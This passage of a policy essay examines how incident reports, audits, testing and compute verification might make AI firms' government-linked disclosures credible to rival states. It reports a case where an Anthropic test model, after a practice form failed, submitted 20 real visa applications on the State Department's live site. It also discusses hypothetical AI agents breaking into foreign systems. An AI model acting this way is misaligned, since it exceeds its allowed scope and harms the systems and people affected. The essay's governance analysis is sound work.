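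In January, a foreign government will be able to see whether each company has named an auditor, but it may see nothing else because the findings go to the board. Britain's inspection of Huawei was much more open because the oversight board published the auditors' conclusions.

### Reporting incidents to Washington

In October the administration went further when the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told all developers to immediately disclose incidents like one Anthropic had reported to the State Department (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). One of Anthropic's test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's real website. The model was supposed to fill out a practice form but looked for the real one when the practice version failed to load (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming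 a Building Block of AI Governance*).

The visa episode shows that a government can add detail to a firm's disclosure and serve as a second witness with its own records. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public report did not name the systems its models had used. A State Department official named the department's website, gave the number of applications, and said the department had processed none of them. But the department had its own records because it was the victim. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's website, American officials would have had only Anthropic's logs.

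Aydogan writes that the task force described reporting as a national-security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but specified no penalties. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force warned companies it would not tolerate "delayed notification", but discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting. For now, a firm takes a clearer legal risk by sending Washington a false report than by sending none. This makes the reports Washington receives more believable, but does little to show that they are complete.

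Officials may also promise leniency to encourage more reports. The software vendor Emergent's page *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says that the task force has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. This would weaken the threat of punishment, but the additional reports could still make it worthwhile. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration. They send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names.

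The AI task force has made the opposite choice about who receives the reports. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael, the defense undersecretary whose memo justified the Pentagon's action against Anthropic, is designing the reporting system. An honest report about a break-in at a Chinese power company would describe a way into the company's network, so Chinese officials could reasonably worry that the Pentagon would read it before the company did.

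### When one government answers to another

Contracts, tests and audits all leave enforcement to Americans. A rival government has grounds for its own complaint only when Washington makes a statement in its own name. Suppose an American firm reports a break-in to Washington, officials check the account, and Washington then assures Beijing through the incident channel that no American agency was involved. If that assurance is false, Beijing can hold the United States responsible without having to pursue a company in an American court.

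International law does not normally make a state responsible for what a private company does. The UN's International Law Commission set out the main exceptions in 2001. A state is responsible if it directed or controlled the conduct, gave the company public powers to exercise, or later adopted the conduct as its own. In 1980 the International Court of Justice applied the idea of adoption to Iran, whose leaders had approved and prolonged the students' occupation of the American embassy in Tehran. Passing on a firm's incident report would fall far short of that, so the US government would be responsible for its own assurance but not automatically for the break-in.

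A promise can bind a state more firmly than a description of past events. In 1974 the same court held that France had to keep its public promise to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, even though the promise was not part of a treaty. If the US government publicly promised that no American agency would use the files an AI agent had taken, and clearly meant to commit itself, China could argue that the promise was legally binding. A firm cannot make that promise because it does not control the agencies.

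Incident reporting could also make it harder for Washington to stay silent. In 1949 the court held Albania responsible for the damage that mines in its waters had done to two British warships, because it concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. Governments disagree about how far a similar duty applies to computer networks. But once a developer has told the task force that its agent is loose in a foreign system, Washington can no longer claim it didn't know. This may be the largest benefit of partnership to a rival, although it also gives officials a reason to prefer not to be told.

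Enforcement between powerful states is weak. Neither the United States nor China accepts the court's general jurisdiction, and both can veto action by the UN Security Council. China could respond by demanding compensation or, within limits, suspending some of its own obligations toward the United States. After the 1999 embassy bombing in Belgrade, the United States agreed to pay China $28 million for the building and $4.5 million for the dead and injured, though it described the payment for the victims as voluntary. China had already rejected the American explanation that the bombing was an accident, so a state may pay for damage without convincing the other state that it was accidental.

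The same rules apply to China. Beijing has ample power to punish a Chinese developer that lies to it, but outsiders seldom see it do so. An assurance from the Chinese government might therefore add more credibility to a developer's report than domestic enforcement does. Either government can also withhold an assurance. If Washington vouched for most incident reports but refused to vouch for one, Beijing would learn something from that.

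### Which disclosures gain most

Incident reports about commercial products probably gain the most from partnership. When a firm admits that its AI agent broke into a system, foreign readers already have good reason to believe it. They are less sure whether the report lists every victim and whether the state was involved. The risk of prosecution gives the firm a reason to be accurate about the victims it names, and only Washington can say whether its agencies were involved. But foreign readers benefit only if Washington shares the report abroad, and so far the task force has made demands only about what companies tell Washington.

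Government partnership adds some credibility to a firm's reassurances if they concern a result that testers can measure and publish, such as how often a model refuses to help with a chemical weapon. Testing can also make warnings about a model's capabilities more credible. The government can also back a warning with an action that requires sacrifice, as it did when it cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models in June.

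Government partnership adds much less credibility to a firm's accusations against a rival. A firm that knowingly gave the FBI false evidence against a Chinese company would be committing a crime, but American officials have little reason to look hard for mistakes in an accusation that suits them. They may also keep the supporting evidence secret, in which case a foreign reader learns only that they agree with the firm.

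Government partnership adds the least credibility to a firm's reassurance about how its home country's military will use a model. The Pentagon is both the customer that would break any limit on that use and the party with the most power to enforce the contract. It can also agree with the firm to remove the limit, and secrecy rules may then prevent the firm from saying that its earlier reassurance is out of date.

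## Can a firm work with its government and still be believed abroad?

A firm that works with its government is less likely to lie for its own reasons, because officials can punish it, but more likely to repeat a lie that officials want told. A foreign government has to compare the two effects, and a short calculation shows when each is larger. It also shows that a check that neither the firm nor its government controls can help more than heavier penalties.

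### Weighing the gain against the loss

If an AI firm tells a foreign government that its newest model cannot break into well-defended networks, the government should ask how many times more likely the firm would be to say this if it were true than if it were false. This number is the evidence ratio. At a ratio of 1, the firm would be equally likely to say it either way, so the statement provides no evidence. At a ratio of 3, the statement triples the odds that the claim is true.

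Let *k* be the chance that the firm's state dictates the reassurance whatever the truth is. Let *f* be the chance that a firm left to itself gives the reassurance when it is false. When the claim is true, assume that a firm left to itself gives the reassurance 95% of the time, since lawyers or trade secrets may occasionally keep it quiet. Then:

evidence ratio = [0.95(1 − *k*) + *k*] / [*f*(1 − *k*) + *k*]

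The numerator is the chance of hearing the reassurance if it is true, and the denominator is the chance if it is false. For an independent firm that nobody punishes for lying, assumed values of *k* = 0.05 and *f* = 0.40 give a numerator of 0.9525 and a denominator of 0.43, so the ratio is about 2.2.

These numbers are assumptions, as are the others in the table. Nobody has measured *k* or *f* for any AI developer.

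| Firm | *k* | *f* | Evidence ratio | Belief in the claim, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, no enforcement | 0.05 | 0.40 | 2.2 | 69% |
| Partnered and enforced, moderate suspicion of the state | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2.6 | 72% |
| Partnered and enforced, strong suspicion of the state | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 60% |

With these figures, partnership makes the firm more believable as long as *k* is below about 0.37. Above that, the firm would be more believable if it were independent, even though it lies much less often on its own initiative as a partner.

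The break-even point depends on how well enforcement works. A government that punishes a firm for lying to it may not care if the firm lies to a rival, so *f* might fall only to 0.25. In that case, the partnership does harm once *k* exceeds about 0.25.

Punishment also has a limited effect, because fining a firm for its own lies does nothing about statements that its government orders. Even if enforcement were perfect and *f* were zero, the ratio would be 0.95/*k* + 0.05, which is close to 1/*k*. At *k* = 0.60 the ratio is only 1.6, compared with 1.5 in the table. Reducing suspicion of the state has a much larger effect. If the partnered firm in the table brought *k* down to 0.05, with *f* still at 0.10, its ratio would be 6.6, and a reader who started out 50% confident in a statement would end at 87%.

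A check can do about as much. Suppose it catches 80% of false claims and passes all true ones. A false claim then passes one time in five, so passing the check multiplies any firm's ratio by five. Belief in the independent firm's claim rises from 69% to 92%, and belief in the partnered firm's claim at *k* = 0.60 rises from 60% to 88%, so the gap between them shrinks by more than half.

This works only if the state cannot fix the test. If the officials who dictate the reassurance can also guarantee a pass, the partnered firm's ratio at *k* = 0.60 rises only from 1.5 to 1.6, and belief ends at 62%. Even an honest test may not convince a hostile reader. A government that initially gives the claim a 10% chance would reach only 46% after hearing the reassurance from that firm and seeing the test passed.

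The calculation treats *k* as one number, but a reader's suspicion varies with the subject. Beijing might put *k* near 0.05 for a claim about chemical weapons and far higher for a claim about hacking. *k* is also the reader's estimate, so a firm that has never been pressured can still have a high *k*. The formula does not apply to a firm's admissions of its own failures, because its government would seldom want to invent them.

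### What the proposed arrangements would change

| Arrangement | What it would change | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Published contract terms | Lowers *k*, if the terms keep officials away from disclosures | OpenAI has published some clauses |
| Neutrality pledge | Lowers *k*, if readers believe it | Cybersecurity firms have had one since 2018 |
| Separate safety reporting | Lowers *k* | Banks have done something similar since 2003 |
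| Auditors outside the state's control | Adds a check | Auditors exist, but rules on their independence do not |
| Testers from third countries | Adds a check | Several governments have testers, though few are neutral |
| Technical verification of computing use | Adds a check | Mostly research and small pilots |
| Matching duties on both sides | Gives each state a reason to accept checks and not abuse them | Proposals and early talks |

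### Publishing the contract

On 28 February 2026, the day after signing its classified agreement with the Pentagon, OpenAI published some of the clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). They let the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", subject to limits on autonomous weapons and on monitoring Americans. On 2 March the company added language against the deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers.

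Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* credited the company for the additions and asked for more. Some critics want disclosure well beyond one contract. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, complains that military AI has had "minimal transparency", which shields it from scrutiny by the public and Congress.

The two parties could easily publish these clauses at once if both agreed, but the clauses would do little to reassure a foreign reader. The limits on surveillance protect Americans, and the passage on intelligence work refers to rules that require "a defined foreign intelligence purpose". A Chinese official could reasonably read that as confirming that China is a permitted target. Publication might therefore even raise *k* for hacking and surveillance.

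None of the published clauses specifies who controls the company's safety reports. The most useful addition for readers abroad would be a clause barring officials from reviewing, delaying or changing what the firm tells the public about its commercial models. A standard Pentagon clause requires contractors to get approval before releasing information about a contract, so the agreement would also need to exempt safety reports.

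The main objection is that outsiders cannot be sure a published clause is complete or in force. OpenAI said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use its services without a new agreement. It quoted the new clauses on surveillance but no clause containing this promise. In March, The Intercept (2026) pointed out that nobody could tell whether the promise was binding without seeing the contract.

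The later dispute over "minimal refusal rates" made matters worse. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and the Pentagon marked none of the papers it released as drafts. A Pentagon official promised a full account of the supposed mistake, then stopped answering. The government's lawyer said the correct document would follow but could not say when. A foreign embassy has little chance of establishing which text is final if an American news organization cannot do so with a lawsuit.

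OpenAI also says its setup lets it "independently verify" that the military respects its limits. The model runs in the cloud, behind safety filters that OpenAI controls, and some OpenAI engineers have security clearances. OpenAI could therefore know much more about military use of its model than Anthropic knows about what happens to Claude. But a foreign government would still have to take OpenAI's word for what the filters found, and secrecy rules may prevent the engineers from telling anyone.

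Congress could give an account of military AI use that does not depend on the firm. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a bill that U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, would require the Pentagon to notify the armed services committees at least 15 days before it first deploys a category of high-risk AI. The categories include support for lethal targeting and cyber operations with effects outside the Pentagon's own systems. Each notice would describe the testing, the safeguards and the people accountable. In extraordinary circumstances, the Pentagon could notify the committees up to 48 hours after deployment.

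The bill went to committee. Its notices would go to lawmakers rather than the public, but it would put some of the rules into law. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar quoted in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), doubts that "regulation by contract" is well suited to questions such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. Her doubt applies even more strongly for readers abroad, because the parties to a contract can rewrite it without telling anyone, which Congress can't do with a public law.

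### Neutrality pledges

In 2017 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, proposed that technology companies become a "neutral Digital Switzerland" that protects customers everywhere and helps nobody attack them. In April 2018, 34 companies including Microsoft, Cisco and Facebook signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord. They promised to defend all their customers and not to help governments launch cyberattacks against innocent citizens and businesses. More than 150 companies have now joined.

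AI developers could sign a similar pledge within weeks, but the 2018 pledge has weaknesses. It has no inspectors or penalties, and each company decides for itself who is innocent. No Chinese or Russian firm was among the original signatories. The pledge also still allowed signatories to do a lot of military work. Seven months after signing, Microsoft won a US Army contract worth up to $480 million for augmented-reality headsets that soldiers could use in combat.

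Beijing does not seem to have given Microsoft much credit for signing the pledge. Microsoft had been a signatory for five years when it accused Chinese state hackers in the Volt Typhoon case in 2023, and the foreign ministry still called its findings part of a disinformation campaign. The ministry might have said this whatever it believed, so the episode is weak evidence of what officials privately thought. It does suggest that a pledge will not protect a firm from being accused of spreading disinformation.

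A promise is more believable when a firm that meant to break it would have little reason to make it. An AI developer that publicly gave up offensive hacking work and turned down valuable contracts would give foreign readers evidence that a signature alone does not. The leading American developers are far from doing this. Even Anthropic, which refused the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, allowed the military to use Claude in offensive cyber operations.

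### Separating safety reports from government work

A developer could instead keep its defense business but make its safety reporting independent of it. AI policy has no well-known model for this kind of separation, but finance does. Around 2000, analysts at American investment banks publicly recommended shares in companies their banks wanted as clients, and some privately ridiculed the same shares. In a 2003 settlement with regulators, ten firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion, give analysts separate budgets and managers, stop tying analysts' pay to investment-banking revenue, and supply customers with research from independent firms.

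In an AI company, the team that writes system cards and incident reports would have its own budget and managers who do not answer to the people who sell to the government. Its members would hold no security clearances, so they would have no government secrets to keep. They could publish without the government sales team's permission, and would log every request from an official to see or change a draft. Anthropic would have to revise its promise to show American officials its threat reports before publication, or at least publish a list of the changes made to each report after officials had seen it.

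Readers could also infer more from such a team's silence. Because it has no secrecy duties, it has fewer excuses for not publishing a report on a commercial model, so a missing report would be more suspicious.

The drawback of using a team without clearances is that it cannot report on classified systems, and it would have to state plainly that its reassurances do not cover military versions. A foreign government worried mainly about those versions would gain almost nothing from the reassurances.

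Separating the safety team would not protect the company as a whole, either. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, the restrictions hurt its entire business. A safety team with its own budget would still know that an alarming report could drive away the firm's foreign customers, and would still feel that pressure from colleagues. Separation makes it harder for officials to quietly edit reports, but it doesn't reduce the fear of retaliation. A firm could separate the team within months without anyone's permission, but outsiders would need an auditor to tell them whether the team was actually independent.

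### Auditors the state neither pays nor clears

Brundage, writing before the 2024 US election, proposed that neutral auditors vouch for particular claims without revealing all the evidence behind them. That would let a firm protect its trade secrets and its users' data. He also suggested requiring certain disclosures by law, so that no company has to reveal information that its competitors withhold. But he noted that no pre-release testing of models had come close to the standard he had in mind.

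The companies that signed the White House Accord are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan reported, so external review is nearly in place. But the arrangement lacks neutrality, because each company picks and pays its own auditor.

Like Desai, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) calls for rules on auditing, partly to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Such rules would protect established audit firms from cheaper rivals as well as protecting the public. The two motives do not conflict here, since foreign readers should worry about a developer that can shop around for a lenient auditor.

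To convince readers abroad, rules on auditor independence would need to go further than most domestic ones. American agencies can drop an auditor they pay, and if its staff need American security clearances, the government can end their careers by withdrawing those clearances. Paying auditors from a fund that collects fees from every large developer, and having an outside body assign them, would remove the financial pressure. Using staff who hold no clearance would remove the threat to their careers.

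An auditor does not have to be independent of every state, though. Britain trusted the findings on Huawei's code because its own agency directed the inspectors, who had passed British vetting. Beijing would probably find an auditor its officials had helped choose more convincing than a Swiss one neither side knew.

American officials would object to giving neutral auditors deep access, because an auditor who can see enough to find a false claim may also be able to steal the model or learn how to defeat its safeguards. The US government is unlikely to let auditors approved by China near the most capable systems, and the Chinese government would probably treat American nominees the same way. Neutral auditing is therefore realistic for commercial models and records of past incidents, but much less so for anything that touches military use.

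### Testers from third countries

Government testing institutes outside the United States could repeat a developer's experiments and publish the results. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested building on the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network would, in stages, run joint tests, agree on safeguards, monitor whether countries follow them and eventually try out inspections of data centers. The result would be an international agency modeled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities.

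Belfield listed the network's members as the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and the EU's AI Office. Every country listed except Singapore and the United States is an American treaty ally. Those alliances would matter less to Brazil or India than to China. If the network is meant to be neutral, it needs testers from countries that buy technology from both the United States and China and want to keep doing so.

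Few such countries have the staff to test a frontier model properly, and the US government may not allow them to. Since the June 2026 order against Anthropic, a tester in Singapore knows that access can end suddenly. If a negative report might lead to that, the tester has a reason to soften the findings. An institute could lower the risk by agreeing on access for a fixed period and announcing publicly when anyone ends it early.

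A tester also has to know that the model it received is the one the firm deploys. A firm could submit a version with strong safeguards but sell a different one, or give its own government a third. To catch this, the tester needs evidence about what the firm's computers are running.

### Technical verification of computing use

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how two countries that distrust each other might test a model together. The test runs in a sealed section of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. The tester never sees the model's internal numbers, and the developer need not see the tester's questions. The chip confirms that the model being tested is the same one customers use.

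Some Nvidia chips already offer a basic form of this. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a determined state, and that the science of testing is immature. A sealed chip can confirm that the right model passed a test, even if the test was a poor one.

Checking the rest of a firm's computing is harder. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), an inspector has to confirm both that the declared work is what the firm says it is and that no undeclared work is going on elsewhere.

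An inspector could check declared work by rerunning small pieces of it on separate machines and comparing the results. If a firm has falsified 5% of its records, rerunning one randomly chosen piece has a 95% chance of missing the fraud. After 31 pieces, the chance of having missed it every time is 0.95³¹, or about 20%. A small sample would therefore be enough to reach the 80% catch rate assumed earlier.

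An inspector can then add up the hours. A data center with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If inspectors can confirm what the chips were doing for 95% of that time, about 1.1 million hours remain unexplained. A forbidden training run that needs 5 million hours could not have taken place there. (These figures are invented too.)

The same AI calculation can give slightly different results when repeated, so inspectors have to tell harmless variation from cheating. They also need a place to run their checks that both sides accept, because the firm will not send its models to a rival's data center and the rival will not trust the firm's. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters of computers that both sides can physically guard.

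*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method that avoids part of this problem. It records the data going in and out of a cluster of AI chips without needing a processor that both sides trust. The record is raw evidence for later checks and does not by itself show whether anyone broke a rule.

Such a record could also support incident reports. If an American firm's agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would suspect that any logs the firm released were written afterwards. A fingerprint of the cluster's traffic, deposited with a third party before anyone knew about the break-in, would make it much harder to fake logs afterwards, though it would not show why somebody gave the agent its instructions.

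Most of this technology is not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 methods on a scale from usable now to speculative, and found that the ones a treaty would most need are the least mature. Cloud companies' billing records are available today. Software can recognize AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but only when the operator cooperates, and nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to hide the training.

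By one estimate that Ansari cites, meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Ansari argues that designers should settle for hardware that reveals tampering, the standard nuclear inspectors use, rather than tamper-proof hardware.

Engineers have begun small trials of AI verification. The hardware company Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a system that taps the network of one rack of Nvidia chips and reruns the rack's work. The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies hope that governments will want what they build. Lucid's arrangement is more reassuring because the attackers control the test plan.

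The political demand is growing too. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, some of them senior executives, asked Washington to help develop tools for slowing AI down if that becomes necessary.

Governments that cannot wait for new chips could send inspectors now to count chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart think this kind of access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. They also describe a fairly simple restriction that needs only small changes to existing equipment. A group of, say, 128 chips would be closely connected to each other but have only a narrow link to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, because text needs little bandwidth, but it could not exchange data fast enough to join a large training run.

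Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs simple and ready to use. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) note in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that people who report securities fraud in the United States can receive 10% to 30% of the penalties, and that three informants shared $83 million after exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money. Brundage would pay rewards worldwide to anyone who exposes a false claim that an AI system is harmless, for example by revealing that a lab showed its auditors the wrong model. But an engineer who told Beijing about a classified American system would probably go to prison, so rewards would work best for commercial models.

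The most serious objection to technical verification is that inspectors may not know about every computer. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that finding hidden computers is the first part of a verification system to fail as dangerous work requires fewer chips. Satellites can reliably spot a data center that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI, which searched public sources only for large sites, located facilities that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It could link 15.7 million chips to the company that owns them, but not necessarily to a building.

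Governments with spies and inspectors would be better at checking a firm's claims, but they could still miss a secret версия of a model because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. Baker and colleagues deal with rules for projects that use thousands of chips for months, while an intelligence agency could run a copy of a commercial model, with its safeguards removed, on much less. Verification may eventually let Beijing confirm that an American firm's public model is the one it tested, but showing that the Pentagon has no other version will be hard.

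Trust in the tools will also depend on who develops them. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, calls for research that both countries can trust and stresses that the available methods differ in maturity. A device built only by American contractors would raise the same question in Beijing as the ciphers the NSA designed.

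### Matching duties on both sides

Few governments will let a rival inspect their companies without getting something in return. If the same disclosure duties applied to American and Chinese developers, each state would have more to lose from cheating. If a false American reassurance came to light, Washington would lose the information it was receiving about Chinese models. Matching duties also make a firm's silence easier to interpret, because leaving blank a line that every other firm has filled in will attract attention.

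Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes that the United States and China share ways of testing for dangerous AI abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. Officials could do this in the government dialogue and leave less sensitive subjects to meetings between private experts. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes including industry representatives alongside technical officials and having both sides review incidents together afterwards. Companies hold most of the facts, so including them would leave fewer intermediaries between the people who know what happened and the people who need to be convinced.

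Brundage suggests that the two sides share information in small steps, each releasing a little more after the other has done so. This suits rivals because neither has to risk much at the start. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, similarly want regular contact to begin before an emergency.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, makes a mathematical case for keeping the cost of monitoring low. He models an agreement between two rivals to pause the most advanced AI development, which is far more ambitious than an exchange of reports. In his model, the rivals can keep cooperating as long as the monitoring needed to deter secret progress costs no more than either gains from the deal. The deal weakens over time because growing computing power lets a cheater catch up faster and leaves less time to respond. If the two countries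 do matching safety research and verify it, the agreement lasts until month 25.5 in his simulation, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. The exact months depend on his assumptions.

The same rules would burden American and Chinese developers differently. American developers run and publish more tests for extreme risks, so Washington might feel that it was giving away testing methods and getting only paperwork in return. Chinese developers release many of their best models for download, which already lets foreigners test them in ways that aren't possible with closed American models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the rivalry leaves any safety talks vulnerable to doubts about intent, access and verification. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts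 see more room for cooperation on weaknesses both countries share, such as cybersecurity.

A sensible first step would be for each government to require its developers to report any case in which one of their AI agents broke into a system in the other country, within a few days of finding out. The report would give the times and the machines involved. The victim could check these against its own records, so this would need no new chips or foreign inspectors in data centers. It would cover only the break-ins that a developer had noticed, and a state could still order a firm to keep quiet about break-ins the state had arranged.
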